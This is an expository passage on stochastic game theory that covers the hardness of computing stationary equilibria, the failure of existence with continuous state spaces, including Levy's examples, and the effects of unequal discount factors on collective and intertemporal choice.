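Hardness also depends on the accuracy required. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, for some constant ε, it is hard to find a profile where no player can gain more than ε from *any* starting state. This is the relevant version for Markov perfection, which requires good play from every state. If the profile has to be good only on average over a given distribution of starting states, their unconditional hardness result applies only when the required accuracy increases in proportion to the number of states. Their hardness result for constant accuracy in this case assumes an unproved conjecture called "PCP for PPAD".

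In 2025 Hansen and Nie simplified the construction and showed that the every-state version is hard for any ε below $(3-2\sqrt{2})/288$, or about 0.0006, when we measure payoffs as averages per period on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not rule out fast algorithms with a coarser tolerance. These results concern the worst case in families of ever larger games, and we can infer little from them about a particular small model such as the resource game, which we solved by hand.

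### What is easier

In turn-based games, stationarity makes the problem hard. If strategies can depend on the date, we can cut the game off at a distant period and work backward. Everything after $\ln(1/ε)/(1-\delta)$ periods changes per-period payoffs by less than about ε. For δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 46 periods. In each state, only one player picks a best action, so we don't need to find a fixed point. Jin and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time unless δ is extremely close to 1.

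The game of keeping and passing illustrates the difference. With one period left, both players keep. The table shows what each would do with more periods left.

| Periods left | Player 1 in A | Player 2 in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Pass | Keep |
| 3 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | Keep | Pass |
| 5 | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | Keep | Keep |
| 7 | Pass | Keep |

The actions never stop changing, however far back we go. If they did, they would form a pure stationary equilibrium, and this game has none. Backward calculation therefore finds good date-dependent strategies but does not lead to the stationary equilibrium. A stationary strategy can be much harder to find, even though it is shorter to write down.

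When players move simultaneously, each step of the backward calculation requires a Nash equilibrium of a one-period game, which is hard to compute. A weaker concept, *coarse correlated equilibrium*, avoids this difficulty. A mediator draws actions for all players together, and no player would gain by deciding to ignore the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium efficiently in a one-period game, so the backward calculation is efficient too. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria remain hard to find, however, because the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium in turn-based games, where only one player acts at a time and there is nothing to coordinate within a period.

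| Solution sought, to a given accuracy | Simultaneous moves | Turn-based |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, date-dependent | PPAD-complete | Polynomial time |
| Nash, stationary | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated, date-dependent | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Coarse correlated, stationary | PPAD-hard | PPAD-complete |

The polynomial-time entries assume that δ is not extremely close to 1 and that the players know the game. If they have to learn the payoffs and transition probabilities by playing, they cannot directly use the backward calculation. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a date-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium in Markov strategies from a polynomial number of trial plays. Earlier methods either needed exponentially more trials as the number of players grew or produced history-dependent strategies.

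Restrictions on payoffs can also help. Jin and colleagues show that a turn-based game has a pure stationary equilibrium if each player receives payoffs in only one state, which that player controls, and these payoffs all have the same sign. They also show that, in such a game, players who take turns switching to better replies reach an approximate equilibrium of this kind in polynomial time. The game of keeping and passing does not meet these conditions, because each player's largest payoff comes in the state that the other controls.

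Zero-sum games are easier when δ is fixed, because Shapley's revision converges at a guaranteed rate. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes at most 132 rounds when δ = 0.9, but the bound rises to about 13,800 when δ = 0.999. Each additional 9 in δ adds one digit to the description of the game but multiplies the number of rounds by about ten, so the method does not run in polynomial time when δ can be arbitrarily close to 1. In October 2025, Hansen and Nie called the exact difficulty of solving turn-based zero-sum games an "elusive open problem".

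### Exact equilibria

An algorithm can write down an exact equilibrium directly only if its probabilities are rational. Hansen and Nie prove that every two-player turn-based game with rational payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor has a stationary equilibrium in rational probabilities, such as the 2/3 and 5/12 above. They also prove that finding an exact equilibrium in these games is in PPAD. Together with the hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues, this makes the problem PPAD-complete, so in this sense exact equilibria of these games are no harder to find than approximate ones.

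With three players this is no longer true. Hansen and Nie construct turn-based games whose data are all rational but whose only stationary equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. The sum can be so close to the given number that telling them apart takes a great many digits. When moves are simultaneous, irrational numbers can arise with just two players who have opposed interests, as in the left-or-right game. An approximate equilibrium avoids this difficulty, and the one-shot test bounds how much any player could still gain by deviating from it.

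## Why can existence fail with a continuum of states?

Economists often measure the state on a continuous scale, such as tonnes of fish or units of capital. The game then has uncountably many states, and it may have no stationary Markov perfect equilibrium even with finitely many players and actions. The existence proof for finitely many states fails here because the equilibrium payoffs of an auxiliary game need not form a convex set.

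### Where the finite proof breaks

Suppose we add weather to the resource game. At the start of each period, everyone sees a new random number $w$, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The weather affects neither payoffs nor the resource. The state now consists of the resource's condition and $w$, and a stationary strategy is a function from $w$ to a probability of conserving.

Kakutani's theorem needs a compact set of strategies, in which every sequence has a convergent subsequence. Suppose we cut the range of $w$ into $2^n$ equal strips, and both players conserve in every second strip and extract in the others. As $n$ grows, the action at a typical $w$ keeps switching, and no subsequence converges. We can restore compactness with a weaker notion of convergence, under which strategies converge if their averages over every interval of $w$ do. The sequence then converges to the strategy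 of conserving with probability 1/2 at every $w$.

The limit strategies, however, are not best replies to each other. With δ = 0.9 and continuation values of 11.38 for Full and 9.31 for Depleted, mutual conservation and mutual extraction are both equilibria of the auxiliary game at Full, so the players choose best replies in every profile along the sequence. In the limit, each player conserves independently with probability 1/2. Conserving is worthwhile only if the other player does so with probability at least 29/54, so each would rather extract. The players took the same action within each strip, and averaging their strategies separately loses that coordination.

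As He and Sun explain, the standard approach is to look for a fixed point among continuation values instead. For a given function $v$ of continuation values, let $P_v(s)$ be the set of equilibrium payoffs of the auxiliary game at $s$, and let

$$R(v) = \{\,f \text{ measurable} : f(s) \in P_v(s) \text{ for every state } s\,\}.$$

Roughly, a measurable function is one regular enough to have a well-defined average over states. If $v$ belongs to $R(v)$, then the one-shot test implies that $v$ gives the values of a stationary equilibrium.

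The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem does not apply because $R(v)$ is generally neither convex nor closed. With the continuation values above, the auxiliary game at Full has equilibrium payoffs of 11.38 for both players or 12.24 for both, and none in between. If we alternate between these payoffs on ever narrower strips, the averages converge to 11.81, which is not an equilibrium payoff in any state. With finitely many states, Sorin's proof avoids this problem by searching among strategies.

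### A public signal restores convexity

Suppose everyone sees a fair coin toss before acting. The players can conserve after heads and extract after tails, which gives each of them 11.81 on average. With other signals, they can obtain any weighted average of equilibrium payoffs. We can then replace each $P_v(s)$ by its convex hull, the set of all such averages, and the fixed-point theorem applies again.

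He and Sun credit Nowak and Raghavan, and Duffie and co-authors, with using this idea to prove that stationary *correlated* equilibria exist, in which the players' actions depend on the current state and a fresh public signal. By a theorem of Carathéodory, with $n$ players the signal needs to select among at most $n+1$ equilibria in each state.

The result assumes *absolute continuity*, which means that there is one reference distribution over states such that any set with probability zero under it also has probability zero next period, whatever the current state and actions. This excludes a capital stock that moves deterministically to a level that depends on its current one. According to Levy, the same assumption guarantees stationary approximate equilibria for every positive tolerance.

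But the signal is an addition to the model, and Maskin and Tirole's derivation of the state would remove it. A modeller who relies on the signal must believe that players watch some irrelevant event in every period and coordinate on it.

### Levy's deterministic example

Many early economic applications had deterministic transitions. Levy's 2013 paper shows that such games may not even have an approximate stationary equilibrium.

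For a given δ, the example has a finite number of players who take turns in a fixed cycle. The state specifies whose turn it is and an infinite sequence of digits, each 1 or −1. After each move that continues the game, the first digit drops off and the turn passes to the next player. The player whose turn it is chooses L or R, with the following results:

| First digit | Action | Payoff to the mover | Payoff to the previous player in the cycle | What follows |
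|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | 0 | 1/δ | The next player moves |
| 1 | R | 0.3 | 0 | The game ends |
| −1 | L | 0.7 | 1/δ | The game ends |
| −1 | R | 0 | 0 | The next player moves |

A player who lets the game continue receives 1/δ next period, worth 1 today, if the next player chooses L. Let $\ell$ be the probability that the next player chooses L. If the first digit is 1, L is worth $\ell$ and R is worth 0.3. If the digit is −1, L is worth 0.7 and R is worth $\ell$. So a player who is sure of the next player's action wants to match it when the digit is 1 and do the opposite when it is −1. These values omit payoffs from the player's own next turn, which are negligible if the cycle of players is long enough. For δ = 0.9, 58 players are enough to keep them below 1/40.

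Suppose this game had a stationary equilibrium. Each state can be reached from exactly two states, because the digit that dropped off was either 1 or −1. If $\ell$ exceeds 0.4, the player who sees a 1 strictly prefers L. If $\ell$ is below 0.6, the player who sees a −1 strictly prefers L. At least one condition always holds, so players randomise in at most one of the two preceding states. They randomise in neither if the next player's action is certain.

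Now let fair coin tosses determine the digits, and let $p$ be the probability of a state in which the mover randomises. The states that can follow such a state have total probability $2p$, because each has two equally likely predecessors and the mover randomises in only one of them. But the mover also randomises in all these following states, so $2p \le p$. Hence $p = 0$.

Changing any single digit, however far along the sequence, therefore reverses today's action. The player who sees that digit changes action, so the player before does too, and so on back to today's player. In effect, today's player would have to know whether an infinite sequence contains an even or an odd number of −1s.

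No measurable strategy can reverse its action whenever a single digit flips. If a strategy is measurable, we can predict its action with as little error as we like from enough initial digits. But flipping digit $N+1$ reverses the action without changing a prediction based on the first $N$ digits, so the prediction is right exactly half the time. Levy reaches the same contradiction through the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law.

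Existence still fails if we slightly change the payoffs, the transition probabilities or δ. A public signal doesn't help, because only one player has a choice at a time and there is nothing to coordinate. The theorem on correlated equilibria doesn't apply because it requires absolute continuity, which fails when the current state and action determine the next sequence exactly.

Without measurability, expected payoffs may be undefined. Levy notes that the requirement can be relaxed in some games, including those in which each move leads to only countably many possible states, but that players may then need strategies that nobody can construct explicitly.

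### What does extra memory buy?

Levy's game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies even if the strategies can depend on the date. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the mover randomises at date $t$. The same argument gives $p_{t+1} \ge 2p_t$. A positive probability can't keep doubling, so $p_t = 0$ at every date, and we get the same contradiction about digits.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in date-dependent strategies, but it relies on an empty threat. The first player ends the game immediately because the next player plans to choose R in every state, including states where L would be better. If a player's attempt to end the game has a small chance of failing, the game has no Nash equilibrium in date-dependent Markov strategies.

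An equilibrium does exist if players remember the digits that have dropped off. For example, each player can choose L if an even number of −1s has dropped off since play began, and R otherwise. The next player then chooses the same action as the current player when a 1 comes up and the opposite action when a −1 comes up, which makes each player's choice a best reply. The count starts when play begins, so it involves only finitely many digits and avoids the difficulty with infinite sequences.

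This is an instance of a general theorem that Jean-François Mertens and T. Parthasarathy proved in 1987. Every discounted stochastic game with a general state space has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if its action sets are compact, its payoffs are bounded, and its payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with actions. Games with finitely many actions meet the continuity conditions automatically. The transition probabilities don't need to be absolutely continuous with respect to one reference distribution.

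Levy (2015), in *Existence of SPE in Discounted Stochastic Games; Revisited and Simplified*, presents the core of the proof. Instead of one list of continuation values per state, it uses a whole set of them:

1. For each state, collect a large set of payoff lists that the players could obtain.
2. Remove lists that are not equilibrium payoffs of any auxiliary game with continuation payoffs from these sets, and repeat. In the limit, every remaining list is an equilibrium payoff of an auxiliary game whose continuation payoffs also remain.
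3. Let the players carry one of these lists forward as a target. The current state and target determine today's actions and a new target for each possible state tomorrow.

The last step needs a theorem that lets all these choices be made measurably. Non-convexity is not a problem because two histories that lead to the same state can have different targets. With finitely many actions, the targets need not depend on past actions, so the players need to remember only past states. In the game of digits, the parity of the number of −1s serves as the target.

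One period of memory is sometimes enough for an equilibrium to exist. In *On pure stationary almost Markov Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum ARAT stochastic games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2015) study games in which each player's action contributes additively to payoffs and transition probabilities. If each player has finitely many actions and no single state has positive probability of coming next, there is a pure equilibrium in which actions depend only on the current and previous states.

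| States | Stationary | Date-dependent, subgame-perfect | History-dependent, subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite or countable | Exists | Exists | Exists |
| Continuum, with absolute continuity | May fail, but approximate and correlated equilibria exist | Levy left this open | Exists |
| Continuum, without absolute continuity | May fail even approximately | May fail | Exists |

The entries for finite and countable state spaces assume finitely many actions. Levy observed in 2013 that two earlier works on the open question contained incorrect proofs of existence.

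### The second example and its correction

Levy's 2013 paper also contained an example meant to satisfy absolute continuity. The example started from a two-player game by Kohlberg and Mertens whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. Each point on the loop had an associated game with slightly different payoffs, and the argument required every equilibrium of that game to lie far from the point.

Andrew McLennan found that this requirement fails. Levy had listed three equilibria for one of the modified games, but the game also has a continuum of others in which one player uses an action that is not used in those three. McLennan also proved a theorem implying that no other finite game could replace the original one in the construction. Levy and McLennan published the correction in 2015, together with a new example by Levy that works.

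The new game has eight players and states $t$ between 0 and 1. Once the state reaches 1, all payoffs are zero forever. From any $t < 1$, the state moves with probability at most 1/16 to a new state drawn uniformly from $[t, 1]$ and otherwise jumps to 1, so it never decreases.

At each state, players 1 and 2 play a game very close to the following one. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and both receive the same payoff. The pair in brackets, with its signs reversed, determines most of what players 3 and 4 receive.

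| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 (−1, 1) | 1 (1, 1) | 0 (0, 0) |
| Down | 0 (0, 0) | 1 (1, −1) | 1 (−1, −1) |

The equilibria form a path from Up–Left through Up–Middle and Down–Middle to Down–Right. Along this path, the pair in brackets traces three sides of a square around the origin. So no equilibrium gives players 3 and 4 the pair (0, 0), although (0, 0) is an average of equilibrium pairs. The example relies on this non-convexity.

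The other players link today's payoffs to future ones. Players 3 and 4 influence whether play continues, and each has an opponent with exactly opposite payoffs. In equilibrium, player 3 chooses the action that favours continuation with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{16}\omega$, where $\omega$ is player 3's discounted expected payoff if play continues. Player 4 does the same. Two more players respond to these actions, and their responses slightly change the payoffs of players 1 and 2, so that one corner of the square becomes the only equilibrium outcome. This corner pushes the current payoffs of players 3 and 4 in roughly the opposite direction to their future payoffs.

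Let $W(t)$ be the pair of totals of players 3 and 4's equilibrium values over all states from $t$ to 1. Suppose first that only one player matters. If the total from $t$ onward is positive but the value at $t$ is negative, the total from just above $t$ onward is even larger. Similarly, with two players the length of $W(t)$ keeps increasing with $t$. But $W(1)$ is zero because no states remain, so a stationary equilibrium cannot exist.

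The two players who select the corner divide the plane into four quadrants and respond to the quadrant that contains $W(t)$. The construction could still fail if $W(t)$ lay on a boundary between quadrants, because one of the players would then be indifferent and could randomise, and current payoffs might no longer oppose future ones. Levy prevents this by tilting the boundaries by an amount $\rho(t)$ that varies with the state. Because $W$ is an integral, its direction is a differentiable function of $t$ at almost every state. A path of Brownian motion, the movement of a randomly buffeted particle, is continuous but so irregular that it can agree with such a function only on a set of states with total length zero. If $\rho$ follows such a path, $W(t)$ is almost never on a boundary.

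The game has continuous payoffs and no stationary equilibrium for any δ between 0 and 1, whereas the game of digits needs a new design for each δ. It needs both player 3 and player 4 because, if small changes to the base game could make a single player's only equilibrium payoff either 1 or −1, some nearby game would have an equilibrium that gives that player 0.

Existence still fails if we require equilibrium play only from almost every starting state. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) points out that a stationary equilibrium of this weaker kind would imply one that works from every state. However, the game satisfies absolute continuity, so it still has stationary approximate equilibria and stationary correlated equilibria. For applied work, this failure is much milder than the one in the deterministic example.

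### Which models escape the problem?

The weather in the modified resource game can serve as a public signal. If the players conserve when $w$ is below 1/2 and extract otherwise, they achieve the average of 11.81 without a coin. These strategies are stationary in the ordinary sense because the weather is part of the state.

Duggan (2012), in *Noisy Stochastic Games*, proves that a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium exists in general stochastic games with *noise*. Noise is a component of the state that takes any single value with probability zero and is not directly affected by last period's state and actions. Unlike a coin toss, noise may affect payoffs, so rainfall or a daily demand shock would qualify. A uniformly distributed public signal, used in place of the coin, is a special case, so the theorem also implies the earlier results on correlated equilibria.

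The assumption that recent events do not directly affect the shock is too strong for some models. For example, the exit of a large firm may change the distribution of demand shocks. He and Sun's condition allows for this. Its simplest form, called a *coarser transition kernel*, restricts the probability density of tomorrow's state relative to the reference distribution. The density may vary with today's state and actions, but it must not depend on some detail of tomorrow's state. Suppose the state consists of a fish stock and rainfall, and today's events change the relative likelihood of different stocks tomorrow but not of different rainfall levels for a given stock. Players can then use the rainfall to coordinate, because their incentives today depend only on the value for each stock, averaged over rainfall.

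The more general *decomposable* form allows the density to be a sum of finitely many terms, each the product of a factor of this coarse kind and a fixed factor that may depend on every detail of tomorrow's state. Last period's discrete choices, such as entry, exit or a price in whole pennies, can therefore directly change the distribution of the shock. He and Sun also allow the reference distribution to give positive probability to each of countably many states, as long as the condition holds for the rest.

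The main application extends Maskin and Tirole's duopoly. Two firms choose from finitely many prices, and chance and past events determine which of them may change its price in a given period. The firm with the lower price serves the whole market, and the firms split the market if their prices are equal. Demand shocks depend on current and past prices and on which firms could change their prices. This model has a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium, although Duggan's theorem does not apply to it directly. We could apply the theorem by adding the previous period's discrete variables to the state, but the resulting strategies might depend on information outside the original state.

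Levy and McLennan's game fails He and Sun's condition. From state $t$, the continuing part of the transition has zero density below $t$ and positive density above it. As $t$ varies, these cut-offs distinguish every point from every other, so the state has no detail that the densities ignore and that players could use to coordinate. He and Sun describe their condition as minimal for proofs that work through the auxiliary game, but games that violate it may still have stationary equilibria. With a single player, for instance, each auxiliary game has a unique equilibrium payoff, so the convexity problem never arises.

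These theorems restrict how the state moves but leave payoffs quite general. They suit models in which a continuous shock arrives every period and everyone sees it before acting. They do not apply to a model in which capital accumulates without randomness.

Fabbri and Moroni (2024) prove in *Dynamic Games with Noisy Informational Asymmetries* that stationary Markov perfect equilibria also exist in a broad class of games where each player's private information contains some noise of its own.

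Strategic complementarities, which gave pure equilibria in some finite-horizon games, can also be used to prove existence without convexity. We start from the highest possible continuation values, take the greatest equilibrium of each auxiliary game, and repeat with the resulting values. Under suitable conditions the values fall steadily to those of a stationary equilibrium, and if we start from the lowest values, they rise to those of another. This argument requires both payoffs and transitions to have a special structure, which is reasonable to assume for some investment games but not for the resource game, where depletion is abrupt.

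Existence does not require any of these devices when the state space is countable. Juan Escobar extended the existence result for countable states and compact action sets to payoffs with certain kinds of jumps. A modeller who rounds capital to the nearest dollar can therefore rely on an equilibrium existing. But as the rounding becomes finer, equilibria of the rounded model need not approach a stationary equilibrium of the continuous model, which may not have one.

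### A claim of general existence

In 2022, Jing Fu and Frank Page claimed to prove that stationary equilibria exist under the usual assumptions, including absolute continuity, without further restrictions on transitions. They acknowledged an error in *Corrigendum to “Discounted Stochastic Games, the 3 Property, and Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria”* (2023). They had found values that each player could obtain in some equilibrium of the auxiliary game, but not necessarily in the same one. For example, if the only equilibrium payoffs are (2, 1) and (1, 2), each player can get 2 in some equilibrium, but no equilibrium gives both players 2.

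The corrigendum replaces the claim with a narrower theorem, which requires a reference distribution that gives no state positive probability. The new proof relies on the set $R(v)$ being closed under limits of averages. This property fails in the weather example, where the reference distribution meets the requirement but the averages converge to 11.81, which is not an equilibrium payoff.

The theorem itself also conflicts with Levy and McLennan's example. The game's absorbing state 1 has positive probability under the reference distribution, which the theorem does not allow, but we can replace that state with an interval of states in which all payoffs are zero and from which play never leaves. Whenever the original game would jump to 1, the new one moves to a random point in the interval. No single state then has positive probability, and incentives in the states below 1 are unchanged. A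 stationary equilibrium of the new game would give one for the original game, which has none, so the narrower theorem cannot be correct as stated either.

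## What does a common discount factor add?

All the results so far except Shapley's theorem for zero-sum games let each player have a separate discount factor. A common discount factor matters when we add up payoffs across players, for example to find which plan is best for the group.

### Equilibrium does not need it

The one-shot test of a player's strategy uses only that player's own discount factor. Other players' discount factors matter only because they affect how those players act.

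In the resource game, a player is willing to conserve alongside a conserving opponent if the player's own discount factor is at least 0.4. Suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2 has one of 0.5. Player 1 is still willing to conserve. Player 2 gets 4 from conserving and 3.67 from extracting once, so mutual conservation remains an equilibrium. If player 2's discount factor is only 0.3, conserving is worth 2.86 and extracting once is worth 3.15, so mutual conservation is no longer an equilibrium. Mutual extraction is an equilibrium in both cases, as it is at every discount factor.

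With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the mixed equilibrium also survives, but it is no longer symmetric. Each player has to conserve just often enough to keep the *other* indifferent, so player 1's probability of conserving depends on player 2's discount factor:

$$q_1 = \frac{2+\delta_2}{6\delta_2} = \frac56, \qquad q_2 = \frac{2+\delta_1}{6\delta_1} = \frac{29}{54}.$$

The patient player conserves more often, but only because the opponent is impatient.

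Some existence proofs have assumed a common discount rate even though the result holds without it. In 2016 Arcidiacono, Bayer, Blevins and Ellickson introduced a continuous-time model in which firms get chances to act at random moments instead of once per period. They proved that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists if all firms have the same discount rate and get such chances equally often in every state. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) proves existence without either restriction. The equation for a firm's value includes the rates at which its rivals move, because their moves change the state, but it does not include their discount rates.

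### One objective for the whole group

Suppose a planner chooses everybody's actions to maximise a weighted sum of the players' totals, with a positive weight $w_i$ for each player. We call the resulting plan *efficient* for those weights. If all players have the same δ, we can change the order of summation:

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{\,t-1} u_i(s_t,a_t) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{\,t-1}\left[\sum_i w_i\, u_i(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

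The bracket on the right is a single payoff that depends only on the current state and actions, so the planner faces a Markov decision process. By Blackwell's theorem, a finite game therefore has a pure stationary plan that is efficient from every state. We can find this plan by the single-player revision method, without searching for a fixed point among several players' strategies.

In the resource game with a common δ of at least 0.4, mutual conservation is efficient whatever the weights, because it gives each player the highest possible payoff. Usually players' interests conflict, so the weights matter.

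If discount factors differ, player $i$'s payoff in period $t$ counts with weight $w_i \delta_i^{\,t-1}$, so the relative weights of the players change over time. For example, suppose player 1's factor is 0.9 and player 2's is 0.5. In every period, a planner who weights them equally gives either 1 to player 1 or 2 to player 2. From today's point of view, the two choices are worth:

| Periods from now | Give 1 to player 1 | Give 2 to player 2 |
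|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

The best plan is to pay player 2 now and next period, and player 1 from then on. It is worth 8.1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, or 11.1 in total. But when it is time to switch, a planner who starts afresh with equal weights is back in the top row and pays player 2 again. If the planner does this every period, player 2 receives everything and the total is only 4, compared with 10 from always paying player 1.

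Only the date changes from one period to the next in this problem, so the best plan is Markov but not stationary. No stationary plan is worth more than 10, even with randomisation. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that this pattern is general for one decision maker who adds up rewards with different discount factors. There may be no stationary plan that is even close to optimal, but with finitely many states and actions there is always an optimal Markov plan that becomes stationary from some date onward. As Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria*, adding the date to the state turns the problem into an ordinary discounted one.

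The "players" in such a sum can be the competing aims of one person. Pitis (2023) models procrastination this way in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Play is worth 0.5 per period with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The best plan is to play once and work forever after, which is worth 3.2, but someone who replans every period plays forever and gets 1.

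Pitis's impossibility theorem shows that choosing a suitable discount factor for the group doesn't avoid the problem when the players' discount factors differ. Suppose the group values plans at $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, with the same weights at every date, and discounts its own future by a factor $\delta_G$. Let $V_1'$ and $V_2'$ be the players' values from next period on. They contribute $w_1\delta_1V_1' + w_2\delta_2V_2'$ to the group's value today. If the group is to rank future plans the same way next period, this has to equal $\delta_G(w_1V_1' + w_2V_2')$. When plans can change $V_1'$ and $V_2'$ separately, the two expressions are equal only if $\delta_1 = \delta_G = \delta_2$.

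### Groups that change their minds

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that the difficulty extends beyond weighted sums. They consider people, such as members of a household, who share a stream of consumption and each discount it at a constant rate. A *collective utility function* scores every stream, and the score may depend on the members' preferences in any way. Jackson and Yariv prove that if all members have different discount factors, a smooth collective utility function can be time consistent and respect unanimous preferences only if it follows the preferences of a single member. If the members have a common factor, the group can satisfy both conditions without following a single member by averaging their utilities in each period and discounting the average at that factor.

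Using the average discount factor violates unanimity. Suppose two members have factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and value consumption in proportion to its amount. A proposal adds 0.48 to consumption today, removes 1.4 next period and adds 1 the period after. Each member gains 0.03 at their own factor, but at the average factor of 0.7 the proposal loses 0.01. The impatient member likes the extra consumption today, and the patient member likes the extra consumption at the end. A factor between the two gives the loss in the middle more weight relative to the gains. Jackson and Yariv's proof relies on changes of this kind.

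When its members have different discount factors, a group that maximises a weighted sum of their discounted utilities is inconsistent in the same way as a present-biased player, even if no member is present-biased. In one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, a couple with factors of 0.5 and 0.8 chooses between 10 units of utility today and 15 tomorrow. The sums of their valuations are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If we push both dates back by one period, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. As the dates move further away, the patient member's valuation makes up more of the sum, so the couple appears more patient about the distant future than about the present.

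Jackson and Yariv also ran an experiment in which subjects chose streams on behalf of other people. The streams consisted of tokens in three colours, one for each period, and a recipient's assigned discount factor determined the value of each colour. With a factor of 0.9, the three colours paid 1, 0.9 and 0.81 cents. Three quarters of these planners showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Since nobody had to wait for the tokens, the inconsistency came from how planners balanced the recipients' interests. Just under a third of the planners acted as if they maximised total payoffs, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

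Majority voting causes a different problem. Suppose three voters have factors of 0, 1/2 and 1, extreme values that keep the arithmetic simple. They choose between a steady three-period stream and two alternatives. Early-and-late changes consumption by +1, −6 and +6 in the three periods, and Mostly-early changes it by +2, −6 and +3. Their gains are:

| Voter's discount factor | Steady | Early-and-late | Mostly-early |
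|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

One majority prefers Early-and-late to Steady, a second prefers Mostly-early to Early-and-late, and a third prefers Steady to Mostly-early. Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever at least three voters have the same utility function and no majority has the same discount factor. If these voters also had a common discount factor, they would have identical preferences. Even with a common factor, cycles can still occur among voters who disagree about what is good within a period.

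Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, dispute the conclusion that groups must be inconsistent. They distinguish two properties. A planner is *time consistent* if a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow, and *time invariant* if the rule for ranking future streams is the same at every date. Jackson and Yariv's condition includes time invariance. Without it, a planner can remain consistent by updating the weights. After $\tau$ periods, player $i$'s weight must be proportional to

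$$w_i\,\delta_i^{\,\tau}.$$

In the example with payments of 1 or 2, the weights after two periods are 0.81 and 0.25. The planner then values player 1's payment at 0.81 and player 2's at 0.50, so the planner makes the switch as planned. Fixed weights are time invariant but not consistent. Among non-dictatorial weighted sums, only those for players with a common discount factor have both properties.

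Under this rule, the impatient player's share of the total weight falls below 0.3% after ten periods. Whether that is acceptable depends on how we measure welfare. Millner and Heal show that the changing weights are equivalent to fixed weights on lifetime utility, which includes the payoffs players have already received. By that measure, the impatient player was compensated early for receiving little later. Lifetime utility is a sensible measure for a fixed group of people who started together, such as partners in a firm. Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible for decisions by successive generations. Pitis proposes a compromise in which the weights gradually return to their current initial values, so that the preferences of the first period lose influence over time. Neyman also notes an exception to the impossibility result for intergenerational choices, where Feng and Ke (2018)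 gave conditions under which a planner can respect unanimity, avoid dictatorship and still discount at a constant rate.

### Trade across time

With a common discount factor $\delta$, players cannot both gain by moving payments from one date to another. Suppose payoffs are measured in a good that players can transfer one for one, and player 1 lends player 2 one unit today and gets back $R$ next period. The loan is worth $\delta R - 1$ to player 1 and $1 - \delta R$ to player 2, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and both are indifferent when $R = 1/\delta$.

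If player 1's factor is 0.9 and player 2's is 0.5, the loan is worth $0.9R - 1$ to player 1 and $1 - 0.5R$ to player 2. Both gain from any repayment between 1.11 and 2. At $R = 1.5$, for example, player 1 gains 0.35 and player 2 gains 0.25.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) work out what this means for repeated games in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. Multiplying each player's discounted total by $1 - \delta_i$ gives an average payoff per period. Under a common factor, both players' averages put the same weight on each period, so the resulting pair is always a weighted average of payoff pairs that are possible in a single period. In the planner's example, every plan then gives a pair on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 2), such as (0.5, 1). If the factors are instead 0.9 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2, paying player 2 for two periods and player 1 afterwards gives averages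 of 0.81 and 1.5. Both players prefer this to (0.5, 1), and no point on the line gives both of them at least as much.

Fujishige and Chen (2013) show that with unequal discount factors, the set of possible payoffs typically grows with the length of the game, because a longer game allows more flexible trade across time. The absence of gains from such trade under a common discount factor also depends on discounting at a fixed rate. Kochov and Song (2020), in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, find that even in a symmetric repeated game, players may gain from trade across time if their preferences are not a simple sum over periods.

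A trade that benefits both players at the outset may still not be an equilibrium. In the plan above, player 2 gets nothing from the third period on. If player 2 could secure more than that by refusing to cooperate, they would have no reason to continue, regardless of what they have already received. Lehrer and Pauzner show that many trade plans fail in this way no matter how patient the players are, even though each player expects at least as much from the plan as they could secure alone.

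Markov strategies make lending even harder. An informal debt changes neither payoffs nor feasible actions, so it is not part of the state. If players respond only to the state, nobody treats a defaulting borrower differently, and the borrower has no reason to repay. A legally enforceable debt would change future payoffs, so it would belong in the state.

Players with different discount factors can sometimes trade payoffs over time without enforcement. Suppose two players do well only if they coordinate, and each prefers a different way of coordinating. They can use the impatient player's favourite for a few periods and the patient player's favourite from then on. Each period's actions are an equilibrium of the one-period game, so this schedule is a Markov perfect equilibrium in date-dependent strategies. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*,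 observed this pattern in the laboratory when discount factors differed substantially. Even small differences reduced coordination failures, because they gave players a reason to start with the more impatient player's favourite.

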